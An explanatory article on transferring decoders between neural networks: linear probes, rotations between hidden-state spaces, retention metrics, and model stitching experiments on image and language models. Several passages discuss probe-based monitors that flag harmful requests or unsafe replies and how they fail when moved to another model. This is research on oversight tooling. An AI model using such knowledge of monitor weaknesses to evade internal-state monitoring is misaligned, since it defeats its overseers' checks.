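# Predicting one neural network's behaviour from another's internal representations

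## What it means to read one network with another's decoder

A neural network computes its output in stages, each producing a list of numbers that depends on the input. Researchers can record these numbers and fit a small function, called a *decoder*, that uses them to predict something, such as whether a request to a chatbot is harmful or whether the chatbot's answer will be correct. Reading one network with another's decoder means fitting the decoder on one network and applying it to a second, whose training started from different random numbers and which may also differ in size, design and training data.

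The practical reason to read one network with another's decoder is to avoid building a new decoder for each network. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes an auditor who has built a detector of harmful requests for one model and needs one for its successor. If the old detector can't be reused, the auditor must collect labelled prompts, record the new model's internal activations and refit the detector at every release. There is also a scientific reason. If a decoder also works on a second network, the two networks represent some information in compatible ways, which bears on the claim that networks converge on similar representations as they improve.

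The *home network* is the one the decoder was fitted on, and the *new network* is the separately trained one it is applied to. Most papers call these networks "source" and "target", but they disagree about which is which. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, move small classifiers between language models and call the home network the source. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, feed one language model's internal representations into the output stage of another, and call the home network, which supplies the output stage, the target. Comparing the two papers' results therefore requires swapping the terms in one of them.

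### Layers, hidden states and the output layer

A network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights set in training, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for one input is the network's *hidden state*, or activation, at that layer, and the length of the list is the layer's width. A hidden state is therefore a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer's width. Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Meta, has a width of 4,096.

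Most of today's language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute one hidden state per token at every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these states build up. The model converts each token into a vector, and each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The running total is the *residual stream*, and in work on language models "hidden state" usually means the residual stream after some layer. Anyone building a decoder has to choose which layers and tokens to read from. Tsatsos averages the hidden states of the prompt's last eight tokens at one layer. For multiple-choice questions, Bakker and Louizos read the last position before the answer.

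After the final layer comes the *output layer*, also called the unembedding. It is a matrix $U$ with one row for every token in the model's vocabulary. In the notation of *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), if $h$ is the last hidden state, the model assigns the next token $v$ the probability

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp\big((Uh)_v\big)}{\sum_{v'} \exp\big((Uh)_{v'}\big)}$$

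The output layer computes the score $(Uh)_v$ as a dot product, multiplying each entry of $h$ by the matching entry in the row for $v$ and adding the results. It is therefore a very simple decoder.

### The linear probe

A *linear probe* has the same form, with one row in place of many thousands. The researcher picks a layer, records the hidden state $x$ for a few hundred labelled inputs, and fits a weight vector $w$ of the same length as $x$, plus an offset $b$, so that the score

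$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

comes out high for inputs with the property and low for inputs without it. The usual fitting method is logistic regression. Tsatsos fitted probes on the 450 prompts of XSTest, a test set that deliberately uses the same alarming words in harmless and harmful requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person.

The vector $w$ gives a direction, and the score measures how far $x$ lies along it. Moving $x$ at right angles to $w$ doesn't change the score, so the score is useful only if $w$ points in the right direction.

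The standard measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Many papers report it multiplied by 100. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so computing it doesn't require a threshold.

### Why a copied probe fails

The first obstacle is that the two networks may have different widths. A weight vector with 4,096 entries has no dot product with a 2,048-entry hidden state from Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from Alibaba.

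A decoder trained on one network can fail on another of the same width, because training does not determine which axis carries which information. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out that plugging one network's states directly into another fails even when the two differ only in the order of their neurons, so they train a small layer to join them (a technique called stitching). A transformer's residual stream can be changed in more ways than reordering. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same.

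A two-dimensional example shows how a probe for one network can fail on another. Suppose network A, the home network, has a hidden state with two entries for each restaurant review. The first is 2 for a favourable review and −2 for an unfavourable one. The second is 1 for a long review and −1 for a short one. A probe for favourable reviews is then $w = (1, 0)$ with $b = 0$, which uses only the first entry. Network B, the new network, computes the same thing with every state turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, so that A's $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes $(-x_2, x_1)$.

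| Review | A's state | Probe's score on A | B's state | Same probe's score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| favourable, long | (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 |
| favourable, short | (2, −1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| unfavourable, long | (−2, 1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 |
| unfavourable, short | (−2, −1) | −2 | (1, −2) | 1 |

On A, the probe scores both favourable reviews above both unfavourable ones, so its AUROC is 1. On B, the copied probe reads the entry that now carries length. Across the four pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable review, the favourable review scores higher in one, lower in one and the same in two. A tie counts as half a win, so AUROC is 2/4 = 0.5. B's states still separate the two kinds of review, since a probe fitted on B would be $(0, 1)$ and have an AUROC of 1. A's probe also has an AUROC of 1 on B's states after they are rotated back by sending $(y_1, y_2)$ to $(y_2, -y_1)$.

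A right angle may look like a contrived choice, but in high dimensions it is close to what chance delivers. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, which puts them within a degree or so of perpendicular. Bakker and Louizos tried the copy on real models: Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, which happen to share a width of 4,096 and a depth of 32 layers. Across trivia tasks, probes that stayed on their own network averaged an AUROC of 96.6 out of 100. Copied probes averaged 48.0, with individual results anywhere from 19.6 to 69.5. (A score far below 50 means that the copied direction happens to point partly backwards.)

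Researchers find the rotation between two networks by using *paired inputs*. They run the same examples through both networks, so that each state in one has a known partner in the other, and look for the rotation that brings partners closest together. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did this for nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small public language model. The decoder was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a hidden state from a short list of learned directions. McCann scored it by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect rebuild and 0 for always guessing the average state. Used unchanged on another copy, the decoder scored below 0 in all the deeper layers and as low as −2.11. After one rotation, fitted on a single batch of text, it scored between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations were as large as random ones would be.

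That is the easiest case, since the nine copies share a design and training text and differ only in their random start. Even so, matching the individual learned directions was harder than rebuilding a whole state. When McCann compared how strongly each direction responded to the same text in two copies, the average correlation after rotation was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer.

The axes are not wholly arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that individual coordinates carry special significance in trained transformers, and they tentatively attribute this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. This does little to help a probe copied from one network to another, because an axis can be special in both networks without meaning the same thing in each. McCann's rotations were also no closer to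 a simple reordering of axes than random rotations are.

A copied decoder does work between closely related networks. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to successors that developers had made by training those base models further. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC on XSTest rose or fell by at most 0.027, because a rotation of that size leaves most of the signal along the old direction. The successors inherited their axes from the base models, which does not happen when a network is trained from its own random initialization.

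### The right answer, the coming output and the mistakes

Even if the rotation has been accounted for and the decoder works on the new network, we still need to ask what the decoder has read. When a network is given a multiple-choice question, it produces one hidden state that a researcher can label in quite different ways.

One label is the correct option, which depends only on the input and so is the same for every network. Another is the option that this particular network is about to output. The third is whether those two differ, meaning that the network is about to make a mistake. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) includes both fixed and network-dependent labels. Its labels for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, are the same for every network. For the network-dependent labels, the researchers collected six answers to each question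 from each network and marked the question unknown to that network if none was correct, so the same question can be known to one network and unknown to another.

A decoder that succeeds on the first label, the right answer, can seem to succeed on the others too, because good networks are mostly right. Bakker and Louizos put two-option questions to six language models, which on average chose correctly 95.8% of the time on SciQ, a set of science questions. A decoder that always recovered the right option, but carried no information about the particular network, would match the network's upcoming output on about 96 in 100 of these questions but would not predict any of its mistakes.

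On harder questions, the network's output differs from the right answer more often. The same six models were right on only 68.8% of TruthfulQA's questions, so a decoder that always gave the right answer would match their output only that often. Probes that Bakker and Louizos fitted and tested on the same network reached an AUROC of 99.7 for predicting the network's output on these questions and 89.4 for predicting the right answer. The difference makes sense because, just before answering, the network has nearly finished computing which letter to emit, whether or not that letter is right.

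Mistakes are the most misleading of the labels, since networks tend to fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a given language model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read that model's own hidden states, and others read a different model's states on the same question. Across three models of similar size and five datasets of factual and mathematical questions, the other model's states did about as well in most comparisons. This is weak evidence that one network's states reveal another's mistakes, because any two of these models were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe that had learned only when the other model fails would still be correct that often.

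Ashuach and colleagues rescored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the model's own states now gave better predictions for every dataset and model, by about 5%. On mathematics they still had no advantage. Scores fell sharply for all the probes, including those with full access to the model in question, so some of what makes one network err where another does not is hard to read even from its own internal states. For a transferred decoder, a high score on the right answer is therefore no evidence about mistakes, and a high score on mistakes is weak evidence until someone checks the inputs on which the two networks behave differently.

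### Measuring what survives the move

A transferred decoder's score means little unless it is compared with the *same-network ceiling*, the score of a decoder fitted directly on the new network. For example, Bakker and Louizos took a probe that predicts whether a solution to a maths problem will turn out correct and applied it to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, where it scored 52.4. Probes they fitted on GPT-OSS itself reached about 78.5, so the low score came from the transferred probe reading the wrong part of the network's representations, not from missing information.

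*Above-chance retention* puts the two scores together. It is the share of the ceiling's advantage over guessing that the transferred decoder keeps:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{transferred}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - 0.5}$$

Bakker and Louizos described each hidden state by its distance to a fixed set of examples, then trained probes on these descriptions to flag unsafe replies to prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. Such a probe scored 94.9 on its own network and 86.4 on another. Relative to the chance score of 50, it retained (86.4 − 50) / (94.9 − 50) = 36.4 / 44.9, or 81.1%, of its performance. Dividing 86.4 by 94.9 would give 91% and overstate the transfer, because a coin flip would retain more than half by that measure.

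Retention also depends on the choice of ceiling. An ordinary probe on the raw hidden states scored 96.5 in the same experiment, and against that ceiling retention drops to 78%. Losses that users would notice may also not show up in AUROC. With the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 82.0% of unsafe replies on its own network and 63.5% on the other.

The right baseline for AUROC is also sometimes higher than 0.5, because a classifier that reads only the words of a prompt can do well at spotting harmful requests. Tsatsos's probes beat such a classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts have matched vocabulary, but by as little as 0.03 for one model on a second set of prompts. When the margin is that small, a probe that transfers well between models may rely on little more than alarming words in the prompt.

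Some studies skip the decoder and compare the hidden states themselves. The common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' states for the same inputs, one row per input, with each column shifted to average zero:

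$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result ranges from 0 to 1, with higher values when the two networks represent the same inputs as similar to each other. Rotating either network's representations does not change it. For the four restaurant reviews, CKA between A and B is exactly 1, but A's probe does no better than chance when copied to B.

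## Joining two networks with a trained layer

In the restaurant example, rotating network B's states back by 90 degrees made network A's probe work on them. With real networks, nobody knows the right conversion beforehand, so researchers train a small *stitching layer* to perform it. They test it with a far larger decoder than a probe, consisting of all the home network's layers after some chosen point, including the output. This method is called *model stitching*.

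### How a join works

A stitching layer connects the early part of one trained network, the new network, to the late part of another, the home network. Each network is cut at some layer. The early part turns an input into a hidden state, and the late part turns a hidden state into an answer. Training runs examples through the joined network and adjusts only the stitching layer, while the weights of both original networks stay frozen. The joined network's accuracy is then measured on examples held out of training.

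Write $N_{\le \ell}$ for the new network's first $\ell$ layers, $H_{>\ell}$ for the home network's layers after $\ell$, and $s$ for the stitching layer. The joined network is

$$F_s(x) = H_{>\ell}\big(s(N_{\le \ell}(x))\big)$$

(In this literature the new network goes by "source", "sender", "front" or "bottom" model, and the home network by "target", "receiver", "end" or "top" model.)

Bansal and colleagues score a join by its *stitching penalty*. If $L$ is the error rate and $S$ is the family of functions that the stitching layer may take, the penalty is

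$$\min_{s \in S} L\big(H_{>\ell} \circ s \circ N_{\le \ell}\big) - L(H)$$

If the home network errs on 5% of test images and the best joined network errs on 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. Other papers report relative accuracy instead, dividing the joined network's accuracy by the home network's, which here gives 93/95, or about 98%. The penalty is negative when the new network's early layers supply better states than the home network's own. Nobody can search the whole family $S$, so in practice the minimum is the lowest error that training finds, and a high penalty sometimes means only that training failed to find a better member of $S$.

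A penalty of zero means that the joined network is right as often as the home network, though not necessarily on the same images. Most of the results below are error rates, which have the same limitation.

### Why the stitching layer must be weak

If the stitching layer were itself a deep network, it could learn to classify the images from the new network's activations, then pass the home network's late layers a state that makes them output that classification. The joined network would score well, but the score would reflect the stitching layer's own training.

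Bansal and colleagues therefore allow only simple functions. They work mostly with convolutional networks, which represent an image as a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called channels, at each position. Their stitching layer is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same matrix to the channels at every position and does not mix information between positions. For transformers, they apply one matrix to every token. After the first layers of ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, the matrix has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. Letting the layer combine neighbouring positions in windows of up to 9×9 barely changed the results.

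As a control, they joined the early layers of an untrained network, with random weights, to the late layers of a trained one. The penalty was high when the cut came late, so the stitching layer could not compensate for the random layers on its own. The penalty was low when the cut came early, so a successful join at the first few layers is weak evidence that the two networks learned the same thing. Retraining all of the home network's late layers, as is usual in fine-tuning, is a much less sensitive test. In one comparison, it did not distinguish a trained network's early layers from random ones.

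*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) tested a restricted layer that could only reorder neurons and multiply each by a positive number. Applying these changes before or after a ReLU, the common operation that sets negative values to zero, gives the same result. The researchers joined 32 pairs of small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The networks were about 91% accurate, and at most layers the restricted join lowered accuracy by less than roughly 10 percentage points. A full matrix still did clearly better, so one network's neurons are not simply the other's in a different order. McCann's rotations between language models suggest the same.

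### Joins between matching layers, 2014 to 2021

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, built the first networks of this kind, which they called "Franken-CNNs", to find out whether two networks with entirely different weights capture the same visual information. The home network was AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. They joined it separately to three networks with a similar structure, one also trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of photographs of scenes), and one on a mixture of the two. They trained each stitching layer on labelled ImageNet pictures and measured how often the joined network's first choice was wrong.

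| Cut after | New network trained on ImageNet | On both | On Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| layer 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| layer 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| layer 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| layer 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

AlexNet alone has an error of 43%, so a join after layer 1 adds no error, whatever the new network's training data. The added error then grows with depth, fastest for the network trained only on scenes. Without a stitching layer, the error was above 99%. Even the worst entry in the table is far better than chance, which gives an error of 99.9% on a thousand classes.

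Seven years later, Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether all successful networks learn much the same internal representations, or whether each training run produces its own, incompatible with the others. They call the first possibility the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's line about happy families. Stitching can distinguish the two because a trained layer should not be able to join networks with incompatible representations.

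They first trained two copies of each of six network designs that differed only in their random starting weights. The designs included ResNets of several widths and depths and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They joined the two copies of each design at each layer in turn, and the joined networks' error stayed within about 3 points of the originals' at every layer. Copies trained on separate halves of the data joined about as well.

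Joining networks trained by different methods was a harder case. A supervised network learns from labelled images, while a self-supervised one learns from unlabelled images, for instance by matching two altered copies of the same picture, and researchers then fit a simple classifier on top. Bansal and colleagues took ResNet-50 networks that others had trained on ImageNet with three self-supervised methods, SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, and joined each to a supervised ResNet-50. The penalty was at most 5 points. On CIFAR-10, where they used only SimCLR, it was at most 3 points, which is in the range for two supervised networks with different starting weights. CKA, the similarity measure that ignores rotations, ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across the layers of the CIFAR-10 pair trained by different methods. According to the researchers, those two networks differ mainly in directions that don't matter for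 classifying the images.

Networks trained only to tell animals from objects, or trained with half their labels replaced at random, supplied early layers as good as a normal network's, up to about the middle of the network. Only the network trained entirely on random labels fell short of this.

When the two networks differed in training data or width, the result depended on which one supplied the early layers. Bansal and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images and joined the early layers of each to the late layers of the 10,000-image network. The 25,000-image layers improved it. The 5,000-image layers did no harm at the first few join points but considerable harm in the middle of the network. Similarly, the early layers of a network with twice the channels improved a narrower one, while the reverse join made the wider one worse. CKA can't show this asymmetry because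 it gives the same value in both directions. Between the 5,000-image and 25,000-image networks it fell as low as 0 at some layers, although the better network's layers worked well in the weaker one.

All of these experiments joined layers at the same depth in two networks of the same basic design, using a stitching layer trained on the task itself. Later studies changed each of these conditions, and their results are harder to interpret.

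### Training on labels, on outputs or on hidden states

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, worked on stitching independently of Bansal's group and in the same year. They compared ways of training the stitching layer. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, give the three main ones names and formulas. With CE for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and $y$ for the true label, they are:

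$$\text{hard label matching:}\quad \min_s \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{CE}(F_s(x),\, y)\big]$$

$$\text{soft label matching:}\quad \min_s \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{CE}(F_s(x),\, H(x))\big]$$

$$\text{direct matching:}\quad \min_s \; \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s(N_{\le \ell}(x)) - H_{\le \ell}(x)\rVert\big]$$

Hard label matching rewards correct answers. Soft label matching rewards the home network's own output, with its full set of probabilities and its mistakes. Direct matching ignores the output and rewards a stitching layer that reproduces the home network's hidden state for the same input. When the stitching layer is a matrix, direct matching needs no gradual training. If the rows of $A$ and $B$ hold the new and home networks' states for the same inputs, the least-squares solution is $A^{+}B$, where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a stand-in for the inverse that exists for any matrix. (A column of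 ones added to $A$ supplies the constant shift.)

In the restaurant review example, the three kinds of matching can train the layer to produce very different states. Suppose the home network's "late layers" are just A's probe, which reads the first entry of the state. For a long, favourable review, B's state is (−1, 2) and A's is (2, 1). Direct matching trains the layer to turn (−1, 2) into (2, 1), matching both the direction and the length of A's state. Soft label matching trains it to produce a first entry of 2, which gives the probe's own probability of 0.88, but doesn't constrain the second entry because the probe never uses it. Hard label matching doesn't constrain the second entry either, and it keeps increasing the first. A first entry of 100 brings the probability closer to 1 and so lowers the loss, even though A never produces such a state for any review.

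Csiszárik and colleagues compared trained joins with direct matching on pairs of image networks that had the same design but different starting weights. They trained the joining layers with soft labels, though hard labels gave nearly the same results. On ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10, the trained joins came close to full accuracy at almost every layer. Direct matching did noticeably worse, and its accuracy collapsed at several layers, though it held up on a simpler ten-layer network. Training was most reliable when it started from the direct-matching solution, since training from a random start sometimes got stuck. Relative accuracy rose as they widened the networks.

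They also joined an Inception network trained on ImageNet to one trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes. At the last layer, the joined network kept 97.0% of the home network's accuracy. Always giving the more common answer for each attribute would score 87.6% on the same scale. The joined network therefore kept (97.0 − 87.6) / (100 − 87.6), or about 76%, of the home network's accuracy above that baseline.

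As the trained join improved, the CKA between the converted states and the home network's own states fell. In a more direct test, Csiszárik and colleagues joined a network to itself and added a penalty on CKA, which lowered it to below 0.7 with little change in accuracy. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error of a stitched network in terms of kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA. This is compatible with the experiments, because such a bound can guarantee that well-aligned networks will join without implying that poorly aligned ones won't.

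Athanasiadis and colleagues found that hard and soft labels can behave differently, especially under a stricter test they devised, so whether the two are interchangeable is less settled than Csiszárik and colleagues thought. They also replaced accuracy with a measure of how closely the joined network's class probabilities agree with the home network's on each image, because two networks can have equal accuracy and fail on different images. They propose a compromise between the extremes, which trains the stitching layer to reproduce the home network's states at the join and at every later layer before the output.

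None of these objectives rewards matching the new network's own output, which is what someone trying to predict that network wants. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) describes a version that trains the map until the home network's late layers, fed with converted states, reproduce the behaviour of the network the states came from. A good score on held-out inputs would then mean that those states carry that network's particular answers in a form another network's layers can read. Most stitching work instead trains on the true labels or the home network's outputs, so its successes show only that the home network can read the input from the converted states.

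### Joining layers at different depths

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, dropped the rule that a layer may join only its counterpart. They took all sixteen ResNets that have one or two blocks in each of four stages and trained them on CIFAR-10 to above 90% accuracy. A block is a short group of layers whose result the network adds to its running state. For each of the 256 ordered pairs of networks, they joined every block of the new network to every block of the home network.

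The states often have different shapes, because a ResNet halves the height and width of its grid from stage to stage while adding channels. To go from a large grid to a small one, the stitching layer used a strided convolution, which merges neighbouring positions. To go from small to large, it copied each position into a patch of positions and then applied a 1×1 convolution.

They expected each layer to join well with one or two layers at a similar depth. Instead, a layer joined well with every layer of the home network that came at or before the same relative depth. If the new network has $I$ blocks and the home network $J$, block $i$ fed block $j$ successfully whenever

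$$\frac{j}{J} \le \frac{i}{I}$$

The pattern held between ResNet-18, with 8 blocks, and ResNet-34, with 16. The state halfway through ResNet-18 could replace ResNet-34's state anywhere in its first eight blocks, and the state near the end of ResNet-18 could replace almost any state in ResNet-34. Joins from an early layer into a much later one did poorly. Random networks gave low scores nearly everywhere, so an over-powerful stitching layer does not explain the successful joins.

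Hernandez and colleagues considered two other explanations. A late state may still hold enough information about the image for an early layer to use, since scoring well on CIFAR-10 only requires the stitching layer to convey which of ten classes the image belongs to. Or the stitching layer may "hack" the home network by feeding it states unlike any it normally produces that happen to lead to the right answer. They tried to test the second explanation by measuring how far the converted states lay from the genuine ones. The distances were usually larger than for a stitching layer trained by direct matching, but not by enough to settle the question. Direct matching itself gave low accuracy on these joins, even after thirty passes through the data, compared with four for the label-trained layer.

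A later and larger study, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024), supported the hacking explanation. It joined layers of a network to other layers of the same network and measured how similar they were. Any sensible measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself. Direct matching always did, but a stitching layer trained on labels did so in only 64% of cases for ResNet-18 and 24% for a small vision transformer. Training had started from the direct matching solution, so the label training must have moved the stitching layer away from it.

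They then trained a separate detector for each layer to tell the home network's genuine states from abnormal ones. On the states that label-trained stitching layers produced, the detectors often reached an AUROC close to 1, even when the joined network was very accurate. The exceptions were mainly early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts. When direct matching gave high accuracy, its states looked normal. The abnormal states from label-trained stitching are the real-network equivalent of the first entry of 100 in the review example.

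Joins trained on labels are still informative when they fail. The stitching layer was free to produce any state that worked, so its failure is good evidence that the new network's states lack something the home network's late layers need. This applies to Hernandez's early-to-late joins and to Lenc and Vedaldi's scene network. Successes are weaker evidence, and later work has joined networks that have almost nothing in common. These studies all used image classifiers, mostly small ones. Most work on language models fits an affine map between hidden states. *NinaXander* (2026) connects recurrent networks (which process text one token at a time, carrying a state forward) to transformers through a shared space of states, and says that stitching across architectures had been an open problem.

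### Large networks trained on different data

The pairs of networks that Bansal and colleagues joined had mostly trained on the same images. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) joined large vision transformers trained on different data with different objectives. DINOv2 learned from images alone, and SigLIP2 from images with text. Both have 24 layers. The task was to classify satellite photographs, which neither network had specifically trained for. With the usual linear classifier on top of each network, DINOv2 scored 46.7% and SigLIP2 scored 53.5%.

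In the table, DINOv2 is the new network and SigLIP2 is the home network. Each entry is the accuracy after a final round of training on labels. The rows differ in what the stitching layer learned before that round.

| First trained to match | Cut after layer 2 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (labels only) | 25.1% | 62.3% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP2's state at the join | 33.1% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
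| SigLIP2's final state | 51.7% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

Training on labels alone failed badly at layer 2, contrary to the usual finding that it beats direct matching. Mai and colleagues attribute this to training difficulty, since the signal from the labels must pass back through 22 frozen layers to reach the only trainable weights. Matching the state at the join doesn't solve this either, because the frozen layers can magnify a small mismatch. They instead first matched the state at the far end of the frozen layers.

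At layer 22, the joined network beats SigLIP2's own classifier by 18 points, a penalty of −18. Most of that gain comes from the stitching layer learning the task. When Mai and colleagues used the same layer to join SigLIP2 to itself at layer 22, the result scored 68.9%, so only about 3 of the 18 points come from DINOv2. Their layer was also stronger than the ones Bansal and colleagues allowed, because it had a nonlinear step in the middle. At layer 2, a plain matrix scored 26.1% in this direction, half the nonlinear layer's score, but from layer 6 on the two stayed within 4 points of each other.

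A third network, CLIP, was weaker than the others on this task. When CLIP supplied the early layers, every joined network performed worse than the stronger home network. When CLIP was the home network and a stronger network supplied the early layers, the joined network did well. Width and data showed the same asymmetry. A stitching layer cannot restore information that the early layers discard, but modest later layers can make good use of rich representations.

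Mai and colleagues also used stitching to save computation. A system that runs two vision networks side by side can share their early layers through a stitching layer, and sharing the first 14 layers kept 84% of the second network's benefit for 39% of its computation. *KLAS* (2026) uses similarity scores to stitch networks for the same purpose. In this use, it hardly matters whether the stitching layer produces normal states, as long as the answers are right.

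In one experiment that bears on what the layer has learned, they trained it to match the home network's final states on 1.1 million general-purpose images, with no labels and no satellite pictures, and joined the networks at layer 22. With DINOv2 as the new network, a linear classifier on top scored 53.8% on the satellite task, against 54.7% for a stitching layer trained on satellite images. On a set of animal species, the general layer did as well or better in both directions. A stitching layer that relied on a shortcut specific to one set of labels would not have transferred this well.

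## What a successful join does not show

A successful join does not show that two networks capture similar information about their inputs, though researchers have often read it that way. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) used a stitching layer to join pairs of networks that they had trained to use different information, and the joins succeeded.

### Colours, noise and bird songs

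Smith and colleagues made several versions of MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, by adding coloured backgrounds. In the matched version each digit has its own colour (every 0 is on red, every 1 on green), so either colour or shape gives the right answer. Two other versions pair digits with colours at random. One is labelled by digit, so a network must use shape, and the other by colour, so shape is useless. Smith and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of these two versions.

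They then joined the colour network's early layers to the digit network's late layers at five depths, training and testing the stitching layer on the matched images. The digit network alone classified 97.8% of those images correctly. The joined network did better at every depth, reaching 99.9% when the join came before the first block, so by the usual standard the two networks are fully compatible.

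The colour network's states might still have carried some trace of the digit's shape, although its training never rewarded that. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a new network on plain patches of colour and joined it to a network trained on ordinary greyscale digits. They trained and tested the stitching layer on colour patches alone, with ten colours standing for the ten classes. The joined network reached 100% accuracy at every depth, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on real digits.

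Next they removed the new network. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, with the shape of the hidden state at the join, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. These clusters, which came from no image, also joined successfully into the digit network.

They repeated the experiment with versions of ResNet-50, a larger image network. One had learned to identify ten bird species from spectrograms (pictures of sound). Another had trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with misleading textures, so it had to rely on shape, whereas ordinary ImageNet networks tend to rely on texture. The table shows the joined networks' accuracy in percent for each position of the join.

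| Source of the states | Home network | Before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer | Home network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network, ten classes of photograph | bird songs | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Random clusters, 1,000 classes | ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet network | Stylized ImageNet | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
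| Stylized ImageNet network | ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

The bird-song result is weaker evidence than it seems. The joined network beats the home network only when the join comes before the final layer, where one linear layer is all that remains of the home network. A matrix followed by a linear layer is a linear classifier, so the score shows that an ImageNet network's features separate ten ImageNet classes, which was already expected. The random clusters are stronger evidence because, from block 3 onward, they pass through several of the ImageNet network's frozen blocks and still get the right label.

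### Why these joins work

A classifier's late layers divide the space of possible hidden states into regions, one per class. The stitching layer only has to send each cluster of incoming states into a region that the late layers already label correctly, regardless of what the inputs in that cluster have in common.

Suppose the states for class $k$ gather around a centre $c_k$, and let $t_k$ be any state that the home network's late layers label as class $k$. Put the centres in the columns of a matrix $C$ and the chosen states in the columns of $T$. If the centres are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), then

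$$M = T C^{+} \quad\text{gives}\quad M c_k = t_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

where $C^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. A state $c_k + \varepsilon$ lands at $t_k + M\varepsilon$, and the late layers label it correctly as long as $M\varepsilon$ doesn't push it over a boundary. Random vectors are practically always linearly independent when there are fewer of them than dimensions. ResNet-50's final state has 2,048 entries, so 1,000 random centres fit easily. Earlier in the network the stitching layer has to apply one small matrix at every position of a grid, which is much more restrictive, and that may be why the noise failed before blocks 1 and 2. Smith and colleagues leave open whether longer training would have fixed it.

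The restaurant-review probe from earlier makes the same point in two dimensions. The probe reads the first entry of a state, and a positive value means a favourable review. Suppose a new network processes photographs of cars, with red cars near (0, 3) and blue cars near (3, 0). The matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -2/3 & 2/3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

sends red cars to (2, 0) and blue cars to (−2, 0). If the test labels count red as "favourable", the review probe now has an AUROC of 1 on cars. Flipping the signs in $M$ would make blue cars favourable just as well.

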